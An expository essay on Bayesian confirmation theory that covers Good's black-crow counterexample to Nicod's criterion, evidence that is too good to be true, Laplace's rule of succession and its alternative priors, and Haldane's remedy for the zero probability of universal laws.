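In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967), Good described a situation in which an instance of a generalization clearly counts against it. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Someone draws a bird at random from our world, and it is a black crow.

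The chance of drawing a black crow is 100/1,000,100, or about one in 10,000, if all crows are black, and 1,000/1,001,001, or about one in 1,000, if there is a white crow. The draw therefore favours the world with the white crow by a factor of about ten. Someone who was 90% confident that all crows were black would have odds of 9 to 1 before the draw and about 0.9 to 1 afterwards, so her confidence would fall to about 47%.

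We can see why by splitting the observation into two steps. Learning that the bird is a crow favours the world with more crows by a factor of 10.001. Learning that this crow is black then favours the all-black world, but only by a factor of 1.001, because 1,000 of the 1,001 crows in the other world are black too. The hypothesis entails that the bird is black if it is a crow, but not that a random bird will be a crow, which is much more likely under the rival hypothesis.

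Good used the same distinction to explain why people find Nicod's criterion plausible. They imagine someone who already has a crow and then looks at its colour. If the crow is black, that person should become slightly more confident in the hypothesis. Someone who draws the same bird from all birds should become much less confident.

In this example, the usual assumption that the hypothesis does not affect the chance of drawing a crow is false. That assumption may be reasonable for someone who knows how many crows there are but not their colours. It is less reasonable for a rare species, if whatever would make the species common would also make it more varied.

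### Evidence without background knowledge

In *The White Shoe*, Hempel (1967) rejected the counterexample because Good's evidence included a detailed description of the two worlds as well as the black crow. Nicod's criterion was supposed to apply to the report that an object is a crow and black, considered without any other information. Hempel thought it undeniable that this report supports the hypothesis that all crows are black.

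In *The White Shoe Qua Herring Is Pink*, Good (1968) responded by imagining an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who understands logic and probability but has no experience of the world. The baby thinks it very unlikely that crows exist. If there are no crows, "all crows are black" is true because there are no counterexamples, so the baby thinks it very probable. But if crows do exist, they might well have various colours.

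Suppose the baby gives a probability of 0.99 to there being no crows, 0.002 to there being only black ones, and 0.008 to half of them being black. Its confidence that all crows are black is 0.992, because the claim is also true if there are no crows. It then meets a black crow. If it was equally likely to meet a crow whether all or half of them are black, its confidence falls to 0.002/(0.002 + 0.004), or one third. The crow's colour raises the baby's confidence, but by much less than the crow's existence lowers it.

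Fitelson and Hawthorne call this example "rather lame", because Good had no theory of which probabilities someone without background knowledge should have. They think Patrick Maher met Hempel's challenge in 2004 by developing such a theory from Carnap's work and finding a counterexample within it. Maher's counterexample also works for natural kinds, the categories to which W. V. Quine wanted to restrict Nicod's criterion. But most Bayesians now doubt that there is a correct set of probabilities for someone who knows nothing, so they would reject the terms of Hempel's challenge.

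*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines another candidate for such a starting point. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that no computer can fully carry out. It treats observations as the output of an unknown program and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability.

Leike and Hutter first construct a version of this prior that gives a probability of about 1/2 to an endless series of objects that are neither black nor ravens, such as green apples. It gives about 1/4 to an endless series of black ravens, and slightly less than 1/4 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. The hypothesis that all ravens are black is true in the first two cases, so it starts at about 0.75. Observing a black raven first rules out the endless apples, which provided most of that probability, and the hypothesis falls to about 0.50.

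Their theorems show that the problem doesn't depend on this special choice of prior. If some program could produce the whole sequence of observations, and the sequence contains no non-black raven, then confidence that all ravens are black falls infinitely many times under Solomonoff's original prior, even if every observation is a black raven. Confidence still approaches 1 in the long run.

The endless falls depend on the original prior giving some probability to programs that stop producing observations. If a program stops before producing a non-black raven, the hypothesis counts as true. Each new observation rules out the programs that would have stopped just before it, which removes some of the hypothesis's probability. In a normalized version of the prior, which gives no probability to observations stopping, confidence falls only finitely many times on any such sequence.

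Nicod's criterion still fails after normalizing. If things other than black ravens keep appearing in the sequence, then at least once a black raven would have lowered confidence had it appeared instead. Confidence under the normalized prior also falls infinitely often on some sequences that no program can produce. The proofs don't establish what happens when observations are drawn at random.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is at fault, not Solomonoff induction. They imagine a friend who collects atypical objects. If you knew nothing about ravens and saw a black one in her collection, you would hardly become more confident that all ravens are black.

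### A man 99 feet tall

In his reply to Good, Hempel also pointed out that the same object can support or undermine a hypothesis depending on how we describe it. For example, a black crow may have an albino sister. Describing it as a black crow supports the claim that all crows are black, but describing it as a bird with an albino crow for a sister refutes the claim.

Another well-known example is the claim that all people are less than 100 feet tall. A man 99 feet tall fits the claim, but finding one would make nearly everyone less confident in it. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that an unknown condition turns some people into giants. If the condition exists, she thinks there is a 50% chance that some of them reach 100 feet. Her confidence that everyone is under 100 feet is therefore 0.9999995. She then learns of a 99-foot man and concludes that the condition exists.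 If she was equally likely to hear of him whether or not anyone reaches 100 feet, her confidence drops to 0.5.

If she had learned only that the man was under 100 feet tall, as the hypothesis predicts, her confidence would have risen very slightly. But she knows he is 99 feet tall, which is about two million times as probable if the hypothesis is false. She should use the more detailed description because it includes everything she knows about his height.

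A mildly favorable fact can also lower confidence when it comes from someone who would probably have offered stronger evidence if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a buyer is 90% confident that a used machine is sound and asks the seller for evidence, and the seller mentions only its new paint. If she had noticed the paint herself, it might have been a slightly good sign, since careful owners tend to look after their machines. But most sellers of sound machines could have shown her an inspection certificate. If 10% of sellers of sound machines would mention only the paint, compared with 50% of sellers of faulty ones, her confidence should fall to 64%.

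Psychologists have found that weak evidence for a hypothesis sometimes makes people less convinced of it, and have usually explained this as a mistake. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) presents a model in which favourable evidence lowers a hypothesis's probability if better evidence would have been easy to obtain. So the people in those experiments may have been reasoning correctly, if they had reason to think the presenter would have used any stronger evidence that existed.

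### Agreement that is too good

In each of these cases, confidence falls because the result, or the way someone learned of it, is more probable if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. Repeated results can lower confidence even if the first few raise it. Gregor Mendel's plant-breeding results matched his theory so closely that scholars have argued since the early twentieth century about whether they were genuine.

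In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) explain the effect with a Roman-era pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time for British pots and 30% of the time for Italian ones. But in 1% of pots, half of which are British, the makers added the element themselves, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they come from.

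If every test is positive, confidence that the pot is British rises to 0.954 after five tests. It then falls to 0.62 after 20 tests and approaches 0.50 as testing continues. An ordinary British pot would probably have produced some negative results by then, so the pot is probably one of those with the added element, and the test can't distinguish where those pots were made. If 80% of them were British, confidence would approach 0.80 instead. If the test could distinguish their origins slightly, confidence would still fall for a while but eventually rise towards 1.

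Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups, in which witnesses try to pick a criminal from a group. They take their figures from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. In that experiment, 52% of witnesses identified the culprit when he was in the line-up, and 80% still picked someone when he was absent. With six people in the line-up, an innocent suspect would therefore have about a 13% chance of being picked.

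In the model, the suspect has a 50% prior probability of guilt, and 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because only the suspect matches the description of the criminal. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. The following figures come from applying Bayes' theorem when every witness picks the suspect.

| Witnesses | Probability of guilt if the line-up is certainly fair | Probability of guilt with a 1% risk of bias | Probability that the line-up is biased |
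|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The probability of guilt peaks after three witnesses identify the suspect, and it never reaches 0.95. If he is innocent despite three identifications, the line-up is probably biased, since three witnesses would rarely pick an innocent man from a fair one. A fourth witness therefore has a 71% chance of picking him if he is innocent, but only a 54% chance if he is guilty. So a fourth identification lowers the probability of guilt, even though it was more likely than not.

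Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks after five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence of guilt than three. The exact figures depend on a simplified model in which a line-up is either completely fair or highly biased for every witness. Real bias varies in strength, and the police might run a fair line-up for some witnesses and not others. Gunn and colleagues also had to assume a rate of bias, and they suspect that rates below 1% are too optimistic.

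Gunn and colleagues see an example in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues assume that a judge votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, but that in 1% of trials bias makes each judge vote to convict 95% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote, the probability of guilt is about 0.59 when all 23 judges vote to convict, 0.79 when one dissents, and 0.95 when two do.

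This makes the rule look sensible, but it doesn't show that anyone adopted it for this reason. The Talmud explains that the court had to delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' votes were not independent, because the judges discussed cases with one another.

A possible fault in the procedure sometimes only stops confidence from rising, as it did when the inspector's test couldn't detect a cracked bearing. Computers often check whether a number is prime by repeating the Rabin–Miller test, which every prime passes and any other number passes at most a quarter of the time. If the program works correctly, a non-prime has at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing 64 times. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that after a month in a computer's memory, the program has about a 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ chance of having developed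 an error that makes it accept every number. This risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times as large, and repeating the test can't reduce it. Further passes therefore stop raising confidence that the number is prime, but they can't lower it, because a prime always passes.

The inspector's original test is different, because sound machines fail it 1% of the time. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her gauge is stuck on "pass", whether or not the machine is sound. After 16 passes in a row, her confidence that the machine is sound rises from 0.90 to about 0.9999. But after 1,000 passes in a row, it drops back to about 0.904. Even a sound machine would almost certainly have failed by then, so the gauge is probably stuck, and she has learned little about the machine. If the next run is a fail, she will know that the gauge works and that the 1,000 passes were genuine, so she can be almost certain that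 the machine is sound.

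## What does Laplace's rule say after an unbroken run of successes?

So far, the inspector has known how often sound and faulty machines pass her test. Suppose instead that a factory buys a kind of machine that nobody has used before. Each time someone starts it, it either works or fails, and it works at a constant but unknown rate. If it has worked n times in a row, what is the probability that it will work next time?

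The *rule of succession*, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives the probability that a machine will work on its next trial. If the machine has worked in all n trials so far, the probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one success and 11/12 after ten. If it has worked in only s of n trials, the probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

### Deriving the rule

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), introduces the reasoning with an urn containing two balls. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws a white ball again. Either both balls are white or only one is, and Laplace treats these hypotheses as equally probable at the start. Two white draws have probability 1 if both balls are white and 1/4 if only one is, so the hypotheses now have probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. The probability that the third draw is also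 white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

For the machine, there is a hypothesis for every rate between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule assumes a *uniform prior*, which spreads probability evenly over these rates, so that the rate has a 30% chance of lying between 0.2 and 0.5, for example. If the rate is p, the machine works n times in a row with probability pⁿ. Averaging this over all the rates gives the probability of n successes in a row before any trials:

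∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same calculation, n + 1 successes in a row have a probability of 1/(n + 2). The probability of another success after n successes is the second figure divided by the first:

[1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

Before any trials, the machine has a 1/2 chance of working on the first trial and a 1/3 chance of working on both of the first two. Two successes are more likely than two heads from a fair coin because a first success makes high success rates more probable.

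Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives a proof that needs no calculus. A billiard ball rolls across a table, and its resting place stands for the unknown success rate. More balls follow, and each one that stops to the left of the first counts as a success. After n successes in a row, the first ball is the rightmost of n + 1 balls, which divide the table into n + 2 gaps. The next ball is equally likely to stop in any gap, and it counts as a failure only if it stops in the one on the far right, so the probability of failure is 1/(n + 2).

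### Will the sun rise tomorrow?

The rule's most famous application is to the sunrise, but the example is older than the rule. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces it to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that a person would seem ridiculous if he said it was only probable that the sun would rise tomorrow, even though experience is our only reason to expect it. In 1748 Hume challenged philosophers to explain how we can infer the future from the past. In an undated notebook entry written between 1746 and 1749, Bayes proved one of the rules in his essay, and Zabell suggests that he was answering Hume.

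Bayes's friend Richard Price sent the essay to the Royal Society in 1763, with an appendix that took up Hume's example. Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who sees the sun set and has no idea whether it will return. After one return, the person can give odds of 3 to 1 that the sun's chance of returning is better than even. After a million returns, the odds are about 2^1,000,000 to 1. Price added that no finite number of returns could make the person certain.

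Price's odds are much higher than Laplace's because they measure how sure the newcomer should be that the sun's rate of returning is above one half, whereas Laplace's rule gives the probability of the next return. After a million returns, Laplace's odds for another are only 1,000,001 to 1. The Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist, had given the probability of the next sunrise as 1 − 1/2ⁿ after n days, and Laplace complained that Buffon didn't know the correct method.

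Laplace put the start of recorded history 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, before his own time. Since the sun had risen every day, he said one could bet 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise again. Later writers ridiculed him for this, usually without quoting his next sentence, where he says that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates days and seasons.

Price had also warned that his calculation assumed total ignorance of nature. Augustus De Morgan, the English mathematician who did most to popularise Laplace's work, described the rule's results as minimum values that other knowledge could raise. Zabell concludes that Laplace was calculating only how much confidence an event's repetition alone can provide. An astronomer has much better evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow than a count of past sunrises.

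### How much does one more success add?

After n successes, one more raises the probability of the next success from (n + 1)/(n + 2) to (n + 2)/(n + 3). The gain is

1 / ((n + 2)(n + 3)).

A failure would lower the probability to (n + 1)/(n + 3), a fall n + 1 times as large as the gain from another success.

| Successes so far | Probability of another | Rise after a success | Fall after a failure |
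|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.0064 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.000095 | 0.0096 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

After n successes in a row, Laplace's rule makes another success n + 1 times as likely as a failure, but a failure would lower the estimated probability of success n + 1 times as much as a success would raise it. The expected change is therefore zero, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

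The remaining doubt shrinks much more slowly here than in the inspector's original test, where each pass removed about half of her doubt. Under Laplace's rule, the run has to double in length to halve the chance of failure, because an unbroken run quickly eliminates low success rates but has little effect on high ones. Ten successes make a rate of 0.5 about a thousand times less probable relative to a rate of 1, but they make a rate of 0.99 only about 10% less probable.

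### Starting with more confidence

Someone who already expects the machine to work can replace the uniform prior with a *beta prior*. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each rate p a weight proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

A success multiplies these weights by p and a failure multiplies them by 1 − p. So s successes and f failures produce another beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. The probability that the next trial succeeds is

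(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

The parameters therefore work like imaginary successes and failures added to the real ones. The uniform prior has one of each.

An engineer whose prior is equivalent to 99 successes and 1 failure starts with a probability of 0.990 that the machine will work. Ten successes raise this only to 109/110, or 0.991. If the machine instead fails on its first trial, the probability falls to 99/101, or 0.980.

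Another engineer might also start at 0.990 but be much easier to persuade. Suppose she thinks the machine probably works almost every time, but that otherwise it hardly ever works. A beta prior with a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 roughly describes this opinion. Ten successes raise her confidence to 0.999, while a failure on the first trial would instead lower it to 0.495.

If m is the present probability of success, the next success adds

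(1 − m) / (a + b + 1).

As with any probable hypothesis, a high m has little room to rise. A large a + b also makes the gain small, because one more trial adds little to the evidence or assumptions already in the prior. The two engineers have the same m, but a + b is 100 for the first and 1 for the second, so the next success raises m about 50 times as much for the second engineer.

### Which prior represents ignorance?

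Laplace's rule gives an event a probability of 1/2 before the first trial. Its defenders have often appealed to the *principle of indifference*, the objective Bayesian's rule of spreading confidence evenly. Stanley Jevons, an English logician, illustrated the principle with the claim that "a platythliptic coefficient is positive". Nobody knows what "platythliptic" means, so he gave the claim a probability of 1/2. Keynes replied that we still know something about coefficients and what "positive" means. He asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of 1/2 for a person who knows no Arabic.

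The principle also gives different answers depending on which unknown quantity it is applied to. *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* points out that a uniform prior treats the probability of success as special, when one could equally well describe the same uncertainty using odds. Suppose the new machine works only when two identical, independent parts both work, and someone spreads her confidence evenly over the success rate of one part. She should give the machine a 1/3 chance of working the first time and a (2n + 1)/(2n + 3) chance of working again after n successes. That chance is 0.60 after one success and 0.913 after ten, compared with Laplace's 0.667 and 0.917.

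Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, devised a way of choosing priors that avoids this dependence. For an unknown success rate, it gives a beta prior with a = b = 1/2. After ten successes, the probability of another is 10.5/11, or 0.955. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane's prior uses a = b = 0, so it adds no imaginary results. After at least one success and one failure, the predicted rate equals the observed frequency. But Haldane's prior is *improper*, meaning its weights add up to infinity and can't be probabilities. This remains true after an unbroken run, so the prior gives no valid prediction, although putting zeros into the formula would give a probability of 1.

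The choice of prior still matters after a long run. Under a beta(a, b) prior, the chance that the next trial fails after n straight successes is b/(a + b + n). This is about half as large under Jeffreys' prior (a = b = 1/2) as under Laplace's (a = b = 1), whether n is 100 or a million. Both chances become tiny, but the factor of two may matter to someone deciding how much to spend on insurance.

No single prior may represent ignorance in every subject. *A Natural Law of Succession* (Ristad 1995) discusses a version of the rule that computer scientists use to predict the next symbol in a file. This version adds the same number of imaginary occurrences of each symbol to the observed counts. The number that gives the best compression ranges from 1 for compiled program code to 1/32 for English prose. The philosopher John Norton objects to exact probabilities that no background facts support,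 because they give an inference spurious precision. Zabell holds that possibilities are equally probable when a person judges them to be, and that she cannot derive this judgement from a rule of logic.

### When the order of results doesn't matter

Even with a suitable prior, we need a reason to treat sunrises or machine starts like draws from an urn. The Marquis de Condorcet thought we expect the sun to rise for the same kind of reason that we expect not to draw the one black ball from among ten million white ones. Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, disagreed. He argued, in effect, that the chance of drawing the black ball is one in 10,000,001 for everyone, while people can reasonably disagree about the chance that the sun will rise.

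In the 1920s, the English logician W. E. Johnson replaced the comparison with a precise condition, now known as *exchangeability*. A person judges trials to be exchangeable if she gives every order of the same results the same probability. Laplace's rule satisfies this condition. For example, it gives the series success, failure, success, success a probability of

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20,

and it gives three successes followed by a failure the same probability.

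In 1799, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier considered an urn with a fixed number of balls, each black or white, where every possible number of white balls is equally probable. If someone draws balls without putting them back, the probability that the next one is white follows Laplace's rule exactly, however many balls the urn holds. This result surprised earlier mathematicians, and Zabell explains it by exchangeability. In the urn, as in Laplace's infinite series of trials, every number of successes in the first n trials is equally probable, and so is every order of a given number of successes. The rule therefore doesn't require an infinite series of trials or an unknown rate behind them.

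The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that if a person judges an endless series of trials to be exchangeable, her probabilities are the same as if the trials had an unknown constant success rate. Under almost any prior for this rate, her predictions move towards the observed frequency as results accumulate. But exchangeability doesn't by itself lead to Laplace's rule. Suppose she knows that an urn holds ten white and ten black balls, and she draws them without replacement. The draws are exchangeable, but after she removes a white ball, the probability that the next is white falls from 10/20 to 9/19.

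Laplace recognised another limit, writing that if each throw uses a different coin, past throws give no information about the next one. If each coin's bias is independent of the others, the probability of heads is still 1/2 after ten heads in a row. The order of the results doesn't matter here either, but the throws share no unknown rate that we could estimate from the early ones.

For machines that wear out, the order of successes and failures matters. A failure is more likely late in the series than early, so the trials aren't exchangeable. Applied to people, the rule would give an 80-year-old a better chance of surviving tomorrow than a 20-year-old, because the 80-year-old has already survived four times as many days.

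### Counting in days or hours

Laplace's rule also requires a definite unit for counting trials. This is easy for throws of a coin, but less so for a machine that runs continuously. Suppose it has run for one day without a failure. If each day is a trial, the rule gives it a 1/3 chance of failing during the next day. To count in hours, we need the probability that n successes will be followed by m more, which is

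(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With n and m both equal to 24, this is 25/49, so the chance of a failure during the next day is 24/49, or about 0.49.

| Unit | Chance of a clear first day, before any observations | Chance of failure in the next day, after one clear day | The same, after 1,000 clear days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.000998 |
| Hour | 1/25 | 0.490 | 0.000999 |
| Minute | 1/1,441 | 0.4998 | 0.000999 |

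Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, attribute the disagreement to the priors. Someone who counts in days gives the first day a 1/2 chance of being clear. Someone who counts in hours gives the first hour a 1/2 chance, but gives 24 clear hours in a row only a 1/25 chance. The person counting hours expected the machine to fail sooner, and one clear day isn't enough evidence to make the two agree. After 1,000 clear days, their estimates for the next day are almost identical.

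The formula for m more successes also shows how quickly confidence falls as the forecast gets longer. Keynes reported that a German writer, using Laplace's figures, had put the probability that the sun would rise every day for the next 4,000 years at no more than 2/3. Zabell calculates it as 0.56. The rule gives an unbroken run of any length only about an even chance of doubling before the first failure.

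### Removing the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil avoid choosing a unit of time by assuming that failures can happen at any moment, at a constant but unknown average rate λ. The probability of no failure in time t is then e^(−λt). They look for a prior for λ that stays the same whether one measures time in hours or years. The only such prior weights each rate in proportion to 1/λ. For example, it gives rates between one failure a century and one a decade the same total weight as rates between one a decade and one a year.

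If S failures have occurred during a time T, the posterior weight of each rate is proportional to λ^(S−1) × e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives the probability of no failure during a further time t:

(1 + t/T)^(−S).

The formula breaks down if no failures have occurred. With S = 0 it gives a probability of 1, so the machine would be certain never to fail. Like Haldane's prior, the prior for λ is improper, and a record without failures leaves infinite weight on rates close to zero. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary failure, which makes the probability of no failure

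T / (T + t).

After one day without a failure, the machine has a 1/2 chance of lasting another day, whatever the unit of time. Laplace's rule approaches the same answer as the day is divided into smaller parts. For consistency, they recommend adding the imaginary failure to other records too, which changes the exponent from −S to −(S + 1). If a record begins with the first known event, they don't count that event in S, because starting there guaranteed that the record would contain it.

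One example of the method estimates, as of mid-2022, the chance that Chile will have no further earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. Based on only the three most recent such earthquakes, the first of them in 2010, the chance is about 38% without an imaginary event and 23% with one. Based on the 14 since 1906, it is 44% without an imaginary event and 42% with one. The imaginary event matters much less when the estimate uses many real ones.

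If no real events have occurred, the imaginary one determines the forecast. Under this rule, a bridge that opened yesterday would have a 50% chance of collapsing by tomorrow. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait or the forecast covers a much longer period than the record. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes a similar criticism of the original rule, which gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening in the first period. It recommends choosing a lower starting probability based on similar cases. For the bridge, an engineer could start with the record of other new bridges.

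### Elephants on Mars

The statistician R. A. Fisher noted that the rule of succession follows mathematically from its assumptions, so an absurd result means that the example doesn't satisfy them. Ristad collected several such results. In one, by Laplace's calculation, the sun is about five times as likely to fail to rise tomorrow as a ticket is to win the New Jersey lottery (about one in nine million). The faulty assumption is the uniform prior, which nobody who knows any astronomy would accept.

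He also imagines counting the elephants on Mars once a day. There could be any number from zero to about 22 billion, if each square mile supports at most one. (His figure for the planet's area is about 400 times too large, but this doesn't affect the argument.) For k possible results, Laplace's rule becomes (s + 1)/(n + k), where s is how often one particular result has occurred in n observations. If every count so far has been zero, it would take about 110 trillion years to become as confident of another zero as Laplace was of another sunrise. The wait is so long because treating every number of elephants as equally probable makes "no elephants" almost impossible at the start. Treating "none" and "some" as equally probable instead would reduce it to 5,000 years.

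In Ristad's third example, a computer program is supposed to produce random numbers from a list of about four billion. It has produced every number on the list except one, without repeating any. Anyone watching would expect the missing number next, but the rule gives it half the probability of any other number. The rule's assumption of constant rates is false here, because each number seems to become impossible once it has appeared.

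Ristad proposes a rule that allows for the possibility that some results never occur. With two possible results, it starts with equal probabilities that only one of them will occur and that both will. After n successes in a row, the chance of a failure is

2 / (n² + n + 2),

which falls with the square of n. This rule reaches Laplace's confidence in the sunrise after 1,911 days, and it makes the missing random number almost certain to come next.

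But Ristad's rule uses a different prior for each length of series, so its predictions are inconsistent with one another, unlike Laplace's. It gives the sequence success, failure, success a probability of 1/8, but success, success, failure only 1/16, although its derivation treats every order of the same results as equally probable. A simpler remedy is to keep one prior and give extra weight to the extreme success rates, 0 and 1. Arbital suggests that even Laplace should perhaps have considered "the sun always rises" and "the sun never rises" especially likely from the start. Under his uniform prior, "always" has a probability of zero however many sunrises anyone has seen, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) calls apparently counterintuitive.

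## Can repeated successes make a universal law probable?

Suppose the factory's new machine has worked 1,000 times in a row. By Laplace's rule, the probability that it will work next time is about 0.999. "This machine always works" is a *universal law*, a claim that every case of a kind, including all future ones, has some property. "All ravens are black" is another.

Under the uniform prior behind that rule, the probability of m more successes after n in a row is

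(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 successes, the probability that every trial succeeds is 0.990 for the next 10 trials, 0.500 for the next 1,000 and 0.001 for the next million. It tends to zero as the number of future trials, m, grows. A longer record of successes slows the decline, but the limit is still zero. To work forever, the machine must work for the next m trials, however large m is, so the probability that it always works is zero.

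The law's probability stays at zero because the prior spreads probability evenly over all possible success rates, which gives any single rate, such as exactly 1, a probability of zero. Bayes' theorem updates the law's probability by multiplying it by another number, so repeated successes can't raise it above zero.

Slightly weaker claims do much better under the same prior. After n successes, the probability that the success rate is at least 1 − ε, where ε is any small number, is

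1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1).

After 1,000 successes, the owner can be 99.996% sure that the machine works at least 99% of the time, but she must also be certain that it will eventually fail.

### Accepting a probability of zero

De Morgan noticed the problem in 1847. If someone has examined 100 cases and all of them fit a rule, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all fitting it. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* quotes his remark that this is "at variance with all our notions". De Morgan thought a few instances of a new regularity can persuade people because they also know from long experience that nature tends to follow uniform laws.

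In 1918, the English philosopher C. D. Broad concluded that, on Laplace's assumptions, a law can't have even a moderate probability if its unexamined cases greatly outnumber the examined ones, even if the number of cases is finite. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calculates that if there are N ravens and the first n are black, the probability that all of them are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For 1,000 black ravens out of a million, that is about 0.001. Hutter points out that scientists don't reason this way, since they strongly believe the law despite having seen only a tiny fraction of all ravens.

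According to *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (Lee and Pawitan, 2020), Popper held that a universal law has a probability of zero before any evidence, so evidence can't make it probable. He concluded that science doesn't progress by making theories more probable, and that scientists should instead try to refute them. For example, a single white raven would refute "all ravens are black".

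Carnap wanted a logic in which evidence makes hypotheses more probable, an idea Popper rejected, but laws had zero probability in Carnap's system too. His formula for predictions generalized Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed results, by allowing other numbers of each. The priors behind it are all continuous, like Laplace's uniform prior, so they give zero probability to a success rate of exactly 1. Several critics considered the zero probability of laws a defect.

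### Giving the law its own share of the prior

Harold Jeffreys thought the uniform prior was at fault. He wrote that the low probability it gives to long runs "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1921, he and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch built on Broad's work and argued for setting aside some prior probability for the law itself. Haldane turned this idea into a new rule of succession in 1932.

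Let p be the prior probability of the law, and spread the remaining 1 − p uniformly over the success rates below 1. If the law is true, n successes in a row are certain. If it is false, they have a probability of 1/(n + 1), as in the derivation of Laplace's rule. The overall probability of n successes is therefore

p + (1 − p)/(n + 1).

Dividing p by this sum gives the law's posterior probability:

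p(n + 1) / (1 + np).

The Bayes factor for the whole run is n + 1. The formula gives the following probabilities for the law.

| Successes | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.667 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.990 | 0.9989 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

When p is 0.5, the formula becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace's rule gives the same expression for the probability that the next trial will succeed, but here it is the probability that every future trial will succeed. When p is 0.01, 1,000 successes raise the law's probability to 10.01/11, or 0.91. When p is 0.9, ten successes raise it to 9.9/10, or 0.99.

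Once ten successes have raised the law's probability to 0.99 in this way, an eleventh would raise it by only about 0.0008, while a failure would reduce it to zero.

The next trial can fail only if the law is false. The probability that it is false is (1 − p)/(1 + np), and in that case Laplace's rule applies, so the chance of a failure is

(1 − p) / [(1 + np)(n + 2)].

(Haldane's published formula has 1 in place of 1 − p, which would allow a law with a probability of 1 to fail.) When p is 0.5, the formula with 1 − p simplifies to 1/(n + 2)², compared with Laplace's 1/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/144 instead of 1/12. The difference is much greater for longer forecasts. These are the probabilities of further unbroken success after 1,000 successes.

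| Further trials | Uniform prior | Half the prior on the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.99999 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.9990 |

The last column never falls below 1001/1002, the probability of the law, however many trials are added. If the machine ever fails, the law's probability becomes zero and all later predictions are the same as Laplace's.

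These results also depend on how the prior distributes probability over the machine's success rate if the law is false. The uniform prior makes long runs of success unlikely in that case. An engineer might expect the machine to be very reliable even if it isn't perfect, and use a beta prior equivalent to 99 successes and one failure. The Bayes factor in favor of the law after n successes is then n/99 + 1. Ten successes raise the law's probability from 0.5 to only 0.52, compared with 0.92 under the uniform prior, because a very reliable but imperfect machine would probably have produced them too.

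The idea behind the repair is much older than the formula. In the second century, the Greek physician Galen wrote that we can't tell from a single observation whether the same result will occur always, usually, about half the time or rarely. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes this list as a forerunner of Haldane's prior because Galen treated "always" as a separate possibility.

### Laws about how many kinds exist

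Haldane simply chose a value for p. Jaakko Hintikka, and later Ilkka Niiniluoto and Theo Kuipers, reached a similar result by changing Carnap's assumptions about prediction. Carnap had assumed that the probability that the next bird is black depends only on how many birds someone has seen and how many were black. Their systems let this probability also depend on how many different colours have appeared.

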